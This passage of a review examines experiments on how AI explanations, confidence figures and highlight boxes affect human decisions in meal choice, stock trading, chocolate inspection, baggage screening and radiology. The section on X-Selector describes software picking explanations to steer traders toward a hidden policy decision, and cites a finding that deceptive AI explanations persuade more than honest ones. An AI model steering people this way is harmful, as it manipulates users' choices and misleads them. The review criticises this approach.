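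The visual explanation was also quite different from a heatmap because it named the foods on each plate. People can recognize a bowl of rice without help, but it is harder to know what the rice does to blood sugar, which the text could explain.

Confidence levels produced the clearest gain in accuracy. Perceived accuracy also rose (p = 0.039), while trust did not change significantly. Chen and colleagues report that participants became better at following the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores did not improve final decisions. One difference is that the meal display also estimated the participant's own chance of being right, which people need when deciding whose answer to use.

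That estimate may have given away answers. A language model produced it from the participant's past choices, but the researchers' prompt also told the model which of the two new meals was correct. If someone usually picked the meal with less fat and that was the wrong choice for the new pair, the model could return a low figure, and the participant could infer that the other meal was correct. A real system would not have the correct answer, so this result probably overstates what confidence levels can do.

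The performance display did not raise trust and may have lowered it. The paper's results table shows a significant fall for this group, from 5.06 to 4.28 (p = 0.032), but the text reports that fall for the group that answered questions, and a p-value of about 0.10 for the performance group. A fall would not necessarily be bad, since the chart showed people the AI's mistakes as well as their own.

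Some participants learned about the AI's mistakes from the questions. One noticed that the AI kept mentioning pizza when there was clearly none on the plate, and another said this error made them want to choose the other meal.

How people used the AI's bare answers shows how much an explanation would have to improve. The AI chose the right meal in 1,674 of 2,160 decisions, or 77.5%. The paper's counts give the following results for the cases where it disagreed with a participant's first answer:

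| AI's suggestion | Disagreements | Participant switched to it | Participant kept their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 481 | 200 (42%) | 281 |
| Wrong | 203 | 94 (46%) | 109 |

Participants were about as likely to switch to wrong suggestions as to right ones. Their accuracy rose only from about 65% to 68%, well short of the 77.5% they would have reached by accepting every suggestion. Underreliance was a bigger problem here than the overreliance Chen and colleagues emphasise. Participants missed 281 correct answers by rejecting right suggestions and lost 94 to wrong ones.

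Chen and colleagues also estimated how much information each kind of help gave people to process. These estimates do not predict the changes in accuracy. Confidence levels and the performance display had the same low score (0.60), but only confidence levels significantly improved accuracy. Rating one's own confidence scored 1.20, lower than the text explanations, and did not help. The researchers conclude that people need both a manageable amount of information and clear reasoning from the AI. That may be right, but with two factors and only six kinds of help, many other theories would fit the results as well.

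With 18 people per group, the study could reliably detect only large effects. None of its 30 comparisons of questionnaire ratings before and after the task would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. No group answered a third time without new help, so some of the gains in accuracy may have come from having another look.

### Software that picks the explanations

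A designer can let software choose which explanations to show for each decision, instead of choosing one display for everyone. Fukuchi and Yamada built X-Selector, which does this for people trading a stock in a simulator (*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, 2024).

The system showed traders a forecast from a neural network that analyzed price charts. The forecast gave the chances that the price would rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2%, or stay in between. Each outcome had three explanatory items: a heatmap of the chart and two sentences written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. X-Selector could show or hide each of the nine items, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible displays.

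X-Selector has two parts. The first is a user model, trained on earlier participants' choices, that predicts what the trader will do after seeing a given set of explanations. It also uses the day, the forecast, the trader's gains or losses so far, and the order the trader had planned before seeing the forecast. The second is a trading policy that works out what the trader should do. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to make as much money as possible using the forecasts.

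The software then picks the set of explanations $x$ that should bring the trader closest to the policy's decision:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \big|\,E[d_u \mid c, x] - E[d_{AI} \mid c]\,\big|$$

Here $d_u$ is the trader's decision, $d_{AI}$ is the policy's decision and $c$ is the rest of the situation. Suppose the policy would buy 300 shares. The user model predicts that the trader will buy 150 after seeing all nine explanations, 220 after seeing only the heatmap for a rise, and 280 after seeing that heatmap with its two sentences. The last prediction is closest to 300, so X-Selector shows the heatmap with its two sentences.

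Before testing X-Selector, Fukuchi and Yamada compared simpler rules for which explanations to show. The 242 participants who finished this experiment started with three million virtual yen and traded for 60 virtual days. Some had no AI, some saw only its forecast, some saw the forecast with the three explanations for the most likely outcome, and some saw the forecast with all nine explanations. The researchers used one period in which the forecast was right 75% of the time and another in which it was right 33% of the time, no better than chance.

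With the accurate forecast, three explanations worked better than nine, and nine did slightly worse than none. With the inaccurate forecast, nine worked best. Persuasion explains this better than reading load alone, since nine explanations are just as much to read in either period. The three explanations all supported the forecast, while the nine also included support for the other outcomes. This weakened the forecast's influence, which was harmful when the forecast was accurate but useful when it was not. The number of explanations may matter less than whether they all support the same answer.

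X-Selector gave similarly uneven results. With the accurate forecast, its 39 users followed the policy more closely than people who saw three or nine explanations, and ended with more money. They were behind the group with three explanations until day 16, when the price dropped steeply. X-Selector then combined explanations for a fall with explanations for little change, which may have led people to sell more. With the inaccurate forecast, its 35 users did about as well as the group with three explanations and worse than the group with nine.

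The test favoured X-Selector in some ways. The user model had learned from people trading the same stock on the same days, so it did not have to predict reactions to a new situation. Even so, its predictions correlated with what people did at only about 0.43. The X-Selector users took part in a separate, later experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to X-Selector or the simpler rules. They compared average earnings but did not report a test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

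### The objection that this steers users

X-Selector tries to choose explanations that lead users to make the same decision as the policy, and its formula doesn't account for whether the policy is right. If the policy recommends buying just before a crash, the software will look for the explanations most likely to make the trader buy. A broker who earned a fee on every trade could replace the policy with one that recommends as many trades as possible and leave the rest of the software unchanged.

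Fukuchi and Yamada also showed participants the forecast but hid the policy's decision, because they thought this would give users more autonomy. That decision was sometimes to buy when the forecast favoured a fall or little change. Participants then saw explanations chosen to support a hidden decision that the forecast seemed to contradict. The written explanations were not faithful either, because a separate AI, GPT-4V, was asked to write them for all three outcomes, including those the forecasting network rated unlikely.

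False explanations can be very persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) is titled after its finding. In the experiment, people judged news headlines or trivia statements after an AI called them true or false, with or without a reason. Software that picks whichever explanation changes people's minds most could favour misleading ones.

Fukuchi and Yamada defend this guidance by arguing that users remain free to disagree. They took the idea from libertarian paternalism, which holds that guiding people towards better choices can be acceptable as long as they can still choose otherwise. With the inaccurate forecast, X-Selector did not bring users closer to the policy's decisions, and the researchers suggest that people noticed the AI was unreliable and stopped following it. But ignoring the guidance did not earn people more money. In an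 earlier version of the paper, *Dynamic Explanation Selection Towards Successful User-Decision Support with Explainable AI* (2024), Fukuchi and Yamada had instead said that the guidance misled users when the AI was inaccurate.

A designer also cannot avoid influencing users, since showing all nine explanations affected what people did, and so did showing none. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the hidden target and the choice of agreement as the goal than to selecting explanations at all.

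Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, looked at how individuals responded to a related system. It showed explanations through a small robot, which emphasised some of them by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up around its eyes. The researchers sorted 51 participants into four groups by their trades over 45 virtual days:

- Sixteen followed the policy closely and earned the most.
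- Ten traded little and earned the second most.
- Fourteen followed the policy but reacted too slowly when it sold quickly, and lost money as a result.
- Eleven often did the opposite of what the policy suggested, especially in the first half, and did badly.

The researchers take this variety as evidence that the system preserved freedom of choice, but the evidence is weak. They had set the sorting method to produce four groups, and people can choose differently even when software is manipulating all of them. The eleven contrarians are more informative. The policy was good in this experiment, earning 90,000 yen while staying fully invested would have lost 32,500, so these people did worse by resisting it. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest weaker nudges for such users and stronger ones for slow users. Stronger nudges would make the objection more serious, and the researchers acknowledge that they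 still need to test a bad policy.

A better goal would be to choose explanations that lead people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The software can't identify wrong answers with certainty, but it could steer users less strongly when the AI's confidence is low. Fukuchi and Yamada similarly propose weaker, more neutral guidance when the AI is less accurate. Their earlier method, Pred-RC, came closer to the goal of helping people accept only right answers. It predicted whether a user would hand a task to the AI and chose information about the AI's performance that would lead to a better division of work.

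### How long a text explanation should be

Designers who settle on a single text explanation still have to choose its length. *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) tested the effect of length using Japanese explanations for an AI's choice of route. In the first experiment, explanations raised trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, but 300-character explanations raised them no more than 100-character ones.

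The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly among 100, 300 and 1,000. Length did not affect trust. Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that lengthening an explanation beyond about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words, does not change people's decisions.

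The exact threshold is uncertain, because the abstract does not report that 100 characters beat 50. The levelling off is more informative. Even if reading a 1,000-character explanation (about 500 English words) overloaded people, it did not make them accept fewer recommendations. The route choices in this study had no right answer, so the result doesn't show what length would help users notice a bad recommendation. That might take more than 100 characters (about 50 words) if the flaw is in a detail that a short explanation would leave out.

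## Highlights that mark the wrong place: chocolate inspection and baggage screening

Unlike the route choices, a search for a weapon or a flaw has a right answer. A visual explanation marks a place, which can be wrong even when the system's answer is right. For example, a system might correctly report a knife in a suitcase but highlight an umbrella. A user who checks the umbrella may decide that the system is mistaken and let the bag through.

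### Direct and indirect cues

Psychologists studied this problem long before explainable AI. They distinguish indirect cues, which only signal that a target is present, from direct cues, which also show where it is. The luggage simulator in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* could show X-ray images with a direct cue, an indirect cue or no cue. In a search task, a heatmap is a direct cue, even if its designer meant it only to explain the system's reasoning.

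People given an indirect cue still have to do most of the searching. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) point out in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* that such cues sometimes improve detection, but that people often keep searching for themselves and overrule the system even when it is right.

About thirty years of experiments have found that direct cues help when they are accurate and do harm when they are not. People may report a target that isn't there after a false alarm, or overlook a real one when the system marks nothing. If the system marks the wrong place, they may concentrate on the mark and miss a target elsewhere, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. In a 2004 mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, marks on healthy tissue led readers to clear patients who had cancer. Other researchers have found similar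 effects in luggage screening, endoscopic surgery and military terrain monitoring.

The cues that help most also tend to do the most harm when they are wrong. When Krupinski and colleagues marked possible tumours with complete circles instead of broken ones, people found more of the tumours inside the circles but fewer of those outside. In difficult searches, good cues also help more, and misplaced cues lead to more missed targets.

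### Following an arrow to the wrong object

Warden, Wickens and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* with 56 students who wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer graphics on the real world. On each trial, a student studied a picture of an object for five seconds and then looked for it among 48 objects around a room. All the objects were made of coloured toy blocks, and many looked alike.

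Students searched without help or with one of three cues. An arrow pointed towards the target as they turned their heads, a small map showed its position, and an icon kept its picture in view without showing where it was. A standard formula predicts how long such a search takes when people inspect objects one at a time:

$$t = a + \frac{nT}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of objects, $T$ is the time to inspect and reject one, and $a$ is the time to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half the objects. With 48 objects and 0.4 seconds for each, inspection takes nearly 10 seconds, and an arrow that leads straight to the target should remove almost all of that time. The arrow did save about 10 seconds, but Warden and colleagues estimated the 0.4 seconds from the same results, so the match doesn't test the formula.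 The icon made students slower but more accurate than they were with no cue.

For half the students, each cue was wrong on 2 of its 12 trials. On those trials, it led them to a look-alike while the real target was not in the room, so the right response was to report the target absent. These students knew the cues might be imperfect, but their accuracy with the arrow fell from 89% when it was right to 13% when it was wrong. With the icon, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. Students with no cue answered correctly about 65% of the time.

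Warden and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to automation bias, since students apparently followed the arrow without examining the object carefully. Memory may explain part of the difference between the cues. Students with the arrow had to compare the look-alike with a picture they had seen earlier, while students with the icon could still see the picture. The arrow users also took longer to respond when the arrow was wrong, so some of them probably had doubts.

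Despite its errors, the arrow still helped on average. Accuracy across its 10 right trials and 2 wrong ones was about 76%, compared with 74% for the icon and 65% for no cue. A designer comparing only these averages would choose the arrow and might never learn that it led people to the wrong object nearly every time it failed.

The experiment shows that people follow a wrong cue, but it can't show attentional tunnelling, because there was no real target elsewhere for them to miss.

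### One faulty bar among 81

Müller and colleagues tested the effect of a misplaced mark in a simulated chocolate factory. In each trial, participants first read the AI's verdict, either "chocolate is faulty!" or "chocolate is okay!" They then saw a photograph of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of them was faulty. The fault could be a scratch, an air bubble or a hair.

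In one block of trials they got only this verdict, an indirect cue. In another, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". There were five types of trial:

| Trial type | AI's verdict | Actual state of the mould | Position of the box, if shown | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 46.7% |
| Correct rejection | Okay | Intact | No box | 23.3% |
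| Miss | Okay | Faulty | No box | 10% |
| False alarm | Faulty | Intact | On an intact bar | 10% |
| Misplaced box | Faulty | Faulty | On an intact bar, away from the fault | 10% |

The paper describes the AI as 70% reliable, but this counts misplaced boxes as errors even though the verdict on those trials was right. The verdict was right on 80% of all trials, so anyone who accepted every verdict would have been wrong on 20%.

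The researchers simulated the AI by writing the verdicts and placing the boxes themselves, which let them fix the number of each type of error. They also matched the trials in the two blocks, so one participant saw a mould with a misplaced box and another saw the same mould with only the verdict. Without the box, the trial was a correct detection. A real network might have made most of its errors on hard images, and the researchers could not then have told whether the box or the image caused people's mistakes.

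### What the boxes did to speed and accuracy

In Experiment 1, the boxes cut the 30 participants' mean response time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds and their error rate from 14.3% to 8.7%. The verdict alone had not reduced errors compared with trials without AI, so the benefit came from showing people where to look.

Errors fell from 19.3% to 5.0% when the box was on the fault, but rose from 17.2% to 27.4% when it was misplaced.

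Some faults in Experiment 1 were much easier to see than others. Participants missed about 4% of the air bubbles and 45% of the fractures, and the lighting also varied across the mould. For Experiment 2, the researchers recruited 30 new people, used only fractures, made all the bars look the same and increased each block from 90 trials to 150. The search became harder, and both the benefit and the harm from the boxes grew.

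| Trial type | Errors in Experiment 1, without and with boxes | Errors in Experiment 2, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 19.3%; 5.0%* | 32.7%; 1.9%* |
| Correct rejection | 1.9%; 1.1% | 2.8%; 2.2% |
| Miss | 23.3%; 25.9% | 43.1%; 50.9% |
| False alarm | 7.9%; 8.1% | 9.5%; 6.7% |
| Misplaced box | 17.2%; 27.4%* | 29.3%; 54.1%* |
| All trials | 14.3%; 8.7%* | 24.3%; 12.5%* |

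In Experiment 2, people who saw only the AI's verdict made more errors than they would have made by accepting every verdict. When people also saw the boxes, they made fewer errors than the AI.

A misplaced box was about as harmful as a wrong verdict. In Experiment 2, people who saw no boxes overlooked 43.1% of the faults when the AI wrongly said the mould was okay. They overlooked only 29.3% in the trials where the other group saw misplaced boxes, because the AI's correct warning encouraged them to keep looking. Misplaced boxes cancelled this benefit. The group that saw them overlooked 54.1% of the faults in those trials, close to the 50.9% it overlooked after a false "okay".

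False alarms caused much less trouble. People checked the marked bar, saw nothing wrong and correctly answered that the chocolate was okay. The boxes made them faster on these trials, by half a second in Experiment 1 and a second in Experiment 2, without significantly changing their errors.

### Where people looked

People could have scored low on trials with misplaced boxes because they did not look at the fault, or because they looked at it but did not recognise it. Müller and colleagues recorded eye movements to find out which.

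When the box was misplaced, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould, 0.7 seconds instead of 1.2 in Experiment 1 and 1.6 instead of 2.6 in Experiment 2. They also looked at the fault on fewer trials, 75.5% compared with 85.8% without the box in Experiment 1, and 53.6% compared with 74.9% in Experiment 2. These drops of about 10 and 21 points are close to the increases in errors of about 10 and 25 points, so most of the additional mistakes probably came from people who never looked at the fault.

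This effect would not have been visible from response times alone, because people took about as long with a misplaced box as without one. They spent less time looking at the rest of the mould and used the time they saved to look at the box.

People varied a great deal in how long they searched, with no clear split between careful and careless inspectors. Most searched at least part of the mould after finding nothing in the box, and only a few gave up almost immediately. In Experiment 2, individual error rates on these trials ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, and the people who most often answered "okay" also did so quickly.

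### Was this overreliance?

Müller and colleagues found little sign of overreliance. The AI correctly answered "faulty" on these trials, so a participant who trusted it blindly would have been fast and right. Those who answered "okay" were overruling the AI, apparently because they took the empty box to mean that it had no good reason for its verdict and was therefore wrong.

The participants did rely too heavily on the box as an account of the AI's reasons. They may not have known that a classifier can be right while the method that explains it marks the wrong place. They may also have been saving effort. If a system said "dog" and highlighted the grass, nobody would conclude that the picture had no dog, because they could see the dog at a glance, whereas checking the other 80 bars takes much longer.

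Whether it is sensible to stop searching depends on how common misplaced boxes are compared with false alarms. If $m$ is the share of trials with misplaced boxes and $f$ is the share with false alarms, the chance that an empty box comes with a fault elsewhere is

$$\frac{m}{m+f}$$

The system misplaced its box on 10% of moulds and raised false alarms on another 10%. When the box showed no defect, the chance that the mould was defective was therefore one half, and answering "okay" without checking elsewhere was no better than tossing a coin. If the system had misplaced its box on 1% of moulds and raised false alarms on 19%, the chance would have been only 5%, and an inspector in a hurry might reasonably have moved on. The participants could not have known which kind of system they had, because the researchers told them nothing about its accuracy. They could not have worked it out from an overall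 accuracy figure either.

### How an average hides a cost

The total effect of the boxes is the effect on each trial type, weighted by how common that type is. Applying the error rates from Experiment 2 to 1,000 moulds gives the following:

- On 467 correct detections, errors fall from about 153 to 9.
- On 100 moulds with misplaced boxes, errors rise from about 29 to 54.
- On 100 misses, errors rise from about 43 to 51, though this difference was not significant.
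- On the other 333 moulds, errors fall from about 16 to 12.

Total errors fall from about 241 to 126. A factory manager who saw errors nearly halved would probably keep the boxes. That could well be the right decision, but the total would not show the 25 additional errors on moulds with misplaced boxes.

These errors matter more if they always affect the same kind of fault. Suppose a network responds to hairline fractures but its heatmap usually highlights a nearby reflection. Inspectors would miss more of those fractures than they did without the heatmap, even as the overall figures improved. In a hospital, doctors might similarly miss more tumours of one type.

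The average also depends on the mix of trials. When Müller and colleagues gave the five trial types equal weight, errors in Experiment 2 were 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them, so the benefit disappeared. Among moulds that the AI correctly called faulty, the boxes would do more harm than good only if at least about 55% of them were misplaced, assuming that people kept responding to them in the same way. In the experiment, about 18% were misplaced.

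The boxes did help people tell right alarms from wrong ones. Across all the trials in Experiment 2 in which the AI correctly reported a fault, people accepted its verdict 68% of the time without boxes and 89% with them. With boxes, they also rejected slightly more of the false alarms (93% compared with 91%), so the boxes did more than make people more willing to agree. But the boxes didn't help with faults that the AI missed, where there was no box to check.

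### A box is simpler than a heatmap

The boxes were all the same size and had sharp edges, and the correct ones sat exactly on the fault. A Grad-CAM heatmap might spread across several bars or have more than one bright patch. People might then search more widely, which would reduce both the benefit and the tunnelling. They might also find it harder to decide that a marked area has no fault.

The experiment also had no network for the boxes to explain. The boxes helped by marking a location, and a real heatmap could do that only as well as its method allowed. The experiment could not show how often real heatmaps are misplaced.

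About two thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in most factories, so participants had reason to expect a fault. If faults were rare, they might search less after finding nothing in the highlighted box. The participants came from a university pool and had no experience of inspecting chocolate. The moulds contained nothing that resembled a fault without being one, which probably explains why so few participants believed the false alarms.

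### Learning to look elsewhere

Similar drops in performance appear in other searches. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people looked online for a T among similar L shapes, ten letters in all. A simulated AI drew a box around any T it found. In one experiment with 208 participants, the AI was right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the group. The more accurate it was, the better people did overall. But when it missed a T or boxed an L instead, people were right less than 70% of the time on average, however accurate the AI was overall. A separate group with no AI had found about 74% of the Ts.

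Knowing how reliable the AI was seems to have helped. In the group whose AI was right half the time, people who later estimated its accuracy correctly gave the right answer in 85% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 67% for people who overestimated it. This doesn't prove that an accuracy figure would make people search more carefully, because people who already search carefully notice more of the AI's errors, and this may be why their estimates were better.

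In a later experiment, some participants had an AI whose only errors were misplaced boxes, so a box around an L always meant that there was a T somewhere else. They handled misplaced boxes about as well as other participants handled plain false alarms, and better than others handled misses. People can apparently learn to keep searching when a box without a target reliably means that there is a target elsewhere. Matzen and colleagues had also shown all participants an example of a misplaced box beforehand, which may have helped.

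Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, found that misplaced highlights hurt the performance of professional airport screeners too. The 99 screeners in the final sample looked for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images, while a simulated detector put red frames around possible explosives. One group saw false frames only in bags with nothing dangerous in them, another saw them only in bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third saw both kinds.

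Screeners with misplaced frames had a miss rate for knives about 8 percentage points higher. For guns, which are easier to spot, the difference between the first two groups was not significant. The mixed group had half as many misplaced frames as the second group but did no better at finding knives, possibly because a false frame always meant a weapon elsewhere in the second group but not in the mixed group. Trust ratings were about the same in all three groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the missed knives.

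Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that sets off an alarm for a further search instead of letting the screener dismiss the alarm on screen. This prevents an empty frame from ending the inspection, but staff have to open more bags.

Another remedy is to show the mark later. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people missed fewer cancers when the system showed its marks only to confirm a decision than when it showed them automatically, with no increase in false alarms. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also warns designers about marks shown from the start. Showing the mark after a full search prevents it from cutting that search short, but also means it can't save any time.

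### Trust after errors in baggage screening

An explanation's effect may also last beyond the image it appears on. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied how people responded before, during and after a run of AI mistakes. Its 280 participants, none recruited as professional screeners, searched X-ray images of bags for items such as guns, knives and scissors. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next 3 and right about the last 24.

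The study compared two visual explanations. The first, a saliency map made with an earlier method related to Grad-CAM, highlighted the part of the image that had led the AI to its answer. The second, called similar examples, showed two pictures of the same kind of object from the AI's training data. If the AI reported a knife, participants saw either the highlighted area of the bag or pictures of two other knives.

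The researchers also varied the type of error. The three mistakes were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. Explanations appeared for every bag, only for difficult bags, or only when participants asked for them. These choices gave 12 combinations, and two control groups that saw no explanations brought the total to 14 conditions, with about 20 people in each.

After saying whether they agreed with the AI, participants could open the bag to see what was in it, which delayed them by ten seconds. If they did not open it, they did not learn whether the AI had been right. They received a bonus for each correct decision and had a 30-minute limit.

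Agreement fell sharply during the three errors and then returned to about its earlier level. Wang and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust and describe this as trust breaking down and recovering. But they deliberately chose errors that were easy to see, and someone whose trust never changed would still disagree with an AI that called a harmless object a knife. Agreement on the later bags is better evidence of trust, and it suggests that the errors did little lasting damage. In the soldier-detection experiments, students came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them err, though in the baggage study a long run of right answers followed the mistakes.

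During the AI's errors, agreement fell further with the saliency map than with similar examples (odds ratio 0.30). For example, if 30% of people with similar examples agreed with a wrong answer, about 11% of people with the map would. People with the map also made more accurate decisions during the errors. When the AI was right, accuracy was similar with both explanations.

This is plausible for false alarms. A map can show which harmless object the AI has mistaken for a weapon, so a user can check it. Two pictures of real knives show what the AI classifies as a knife, but they may make the false answer more convincing. All the examples came from the class the AI had named, so participants had no pictures of harmless look-alikes for comparison.

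For misses, however, neither group saw a picture, because the AI had found nothing to highlight or match. Participants instead read a sentence saying so. The reported comparison of the two explanations combines false alarms and misses, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the pictures.

The map was better than similar examples at helping people reject wrong answers, but the study doesn't show that it was better than no explanation. Among the 121 people who saw explanations either for every bag or for none, overall agreement was about the same with the map as with no explanation, and higher with similar examples. Decision accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups.

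People opened more bags and asked for explanations more often during false alarms than during misses. Afterwards, people who had seen misses agreed with the AI slightly more than people who had seen false alarms, and rated it less harmful and higher in integrity, even though a missed weapon is usually the more dangerous mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that pictures made the false alarms more obvious, but only false alarms came with pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the error.

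Participants' questionnaire ratings of the AI were generally higher at the end than at the beginning, despite its errors. They first rated it after only two practice bags, and it was correct on 36 of the 39 bags that followed.

People who got explanations on request expressed more trust and confidence in the AI than people who saw them for every bag. Constant explanations may have tired the second group or drawn attention to the AI's weaknesses. The researchers tested the questionnaire's 12 statements separately, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Showing explanations on request rather than for every bag had no significant effect on agreement or decision accuracy. Offering them only on request might therefore make screeners like the system more without helping them find weapons.

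## Heatmaps for people who know the work: factory inspectors and radiologists

Apart from the airport screeners, hardly any participants in the inspection experiments had worked as inspectors. Professionals might get more out of a heatmap, because they know what a fault looks like and can judge whether the marked area contains one. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps on factory workers and radiologists, using real images and working AI models, which made their own mistakes.

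### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In the factory experiment, employees of a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, approved or rejected printed circuit boards shown in 200 photographs. Some boards had a defect, such as a missing component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison, along with the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. A randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap laid over the board. Everyone had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board.

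In the medical experiment, radiologists in the United States decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. They saw a similar score, and about half of them also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. Both the factory workers and the radiologists had more than 13 years' experience on average. The researchers told neither group how accurate the AI was.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty images people caught and the share of sound images they passed. This gives the 7 X-rays with lesions as much weight as the 43 without. In table cells with two figures, the first is for the group that saw only the score.

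| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 22; 26 | 61; 52 |
| Images (with a defect or lesion) | 200 (28) | 50 (7) |
| Balanced accuracy, AI alone | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, people | 88.6%; 96.3% | 79.1%; 83.8% |
| Gain with heatmaps (95% interval) | 7.7 points (3.3 to 12.0) | 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) |
| Defects or lesions found, AI alone | 92.9% | 71.4% |
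| Defects or lesions found, people | 82.0%; 93.0% | 90.4%; 90.4% |
| Gain with heatmaps (95% interval) | 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4) | 0.0 points (−4.5 to 4.4) |
| Right AI answers followed | 93.5%; 98.6% | 72.4%; 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4%; 96.9% | 57.7%; 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s; 4.9 s | 10.7 s; 10.3 s |

Workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone, and 19 of the 26 beat it. Going by the published rates, the workers with heatmaps judged about 197 of the 200 boards correctly on average, compared with 195 for the AI and 187 for workers who saw only the score.

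Radiologists with heatmaps also had higher balanced accuracy than the AI, but they got fewer X-rays right, about 39 or 40 of the 50 compared with the AI's 45. They found more of the lesions but also reported lesions in about 10 of the 43 healthy chests, compared with the AI's 3. Senoner and colleagues note that missing a lesion is worse than sending a healthy patient for another scan, so this caution may have been sensible. Radiologists without heatmaps raised about 14 false alarms each, so heatmaps spared about four of the 43 healthy patients a needless follow-up, with no rise in missed lesions.

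### Did the heatmaps help people reject wrong answers?

Each AI made only five mistakes, of which three were false alarms and two were misses. Workers who saw only the score accepted 15 of the 110 wrong answers they faced in total, while workers with heatmaps accepted 4 of 130. Workers with heatmaps also accepted more of the right answers, so these heatmaps did help people tell right from wrong. But the drop in accepted wrong answers amounts to about half a mistake per worker. The average worker with heatmaps got ten more boards right, nearly all because they overruled the AI less often when it was correct.

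The results for radiologists were different. With heatmaps, they accepted about 10 points more of the AI's right answers and about 7 points more of its wrong ones. The second difference could be due to chance, especially with only five wrong answers, but it gives no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. In the paper's discussion, heatmaps are nevertheless credited with helping experts in general to overrule wrong predictions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) then applies this claim to the radiologists in particular, as evidence that such explanations help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

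Greater willingness to agree would be enough to explain the radiologists' gain. Their AI was right on 90% of the X-rays. If something made people accept 10 points more of all its answers, right and wrong alike, their plain accuracy would change by

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8 \text{ points}$$

The actual rise was also about 8 points, from 71% to 79%. A sentence stating how often the AI was right might have had as large an effect and would have been much easier to produce, but the experiment didn't test this.

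Radiologists also had more reason to agree with the AI's alarms in the experiment, where five of the eight were right, than they would in a real clinic. According to the preprint, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), only about one chest X-ray in 500 shows a lung nodule. If the AI had the same hit and false-alarm rates on such X-rays as in the experiment, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Dismissing false alarms would then be a large part of a radiologist's job with such a system, but the experiment included only three.

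### What a heatmap adds to a score

Senoner and colleagues argue that a heatmap adds no information for the AI, whose prediction stays the same, but helps experts check that prediction against what they know. From a score of 70, a worker can tell only that something may be wrong somewhere on a crowded board. The heatmap narrows this down to one corner, which the worker can compare with the picture of the faultless board.

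This is plausible, but the heatmap clearly gives the *worker* new information by showing a location. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of being shown where to look. A plain red box might have worked just as well, as it did in the chocolate factory when it was in the right place.

The factory heatmaps were also unusually close to the AI's actual method. The software scored each board by its overall similarity to photographs of faultless ones, and the heatmap coloured each part of the picture by how much it differed from a faultless board. If dust on the lens lowered the score, the worker would probably see a bright spot over the dust and immediately understand the mistake. The radiologists' heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which is only an approximation and can't show what the network took for a lesion. This may be why heatmaps helped workers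 reject wrong answers but didn't help radiologists. But boards of one type are meant to look identical, while healthy chests vary a lot, which could explain the difference just as well.

Senoner and colleagues compared the radiology heatmaps with those from two other methods. All three highlighted similar regions, with average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but similar heatmaps can share faults, and no radiologist worked with the other two kinds. The researchers also did not report how often a heatmap marked the wrong place.

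The time data are inconclusive about the proposed mechanism. If heatmaps shorten the search, people should decide faster, unless they spend the saved time examining the marked spot. Average times were almost the same with and without heatmaps in both experiments. But these averages leave out people who didn't finish, and five of the six factory workers who ran out of time had no heatmap, so heatmaps may have saved some workers time. (Including all the excluded workers leaves the gain in balanced accuracy at about 8 points.) Recording eye movements would have shown whether people used the heatmap to check the score.

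People followed the AI more often with heatmaps but didn't report much more trust in it. On a seven-point scale, workers rated the statement "I can trust the Artificial Intelligence System" at 4.9 without heatmaps and 5.0 with them, and radiologists rated it at 3.9 without and 4.1 with.

### The same boards without the experience

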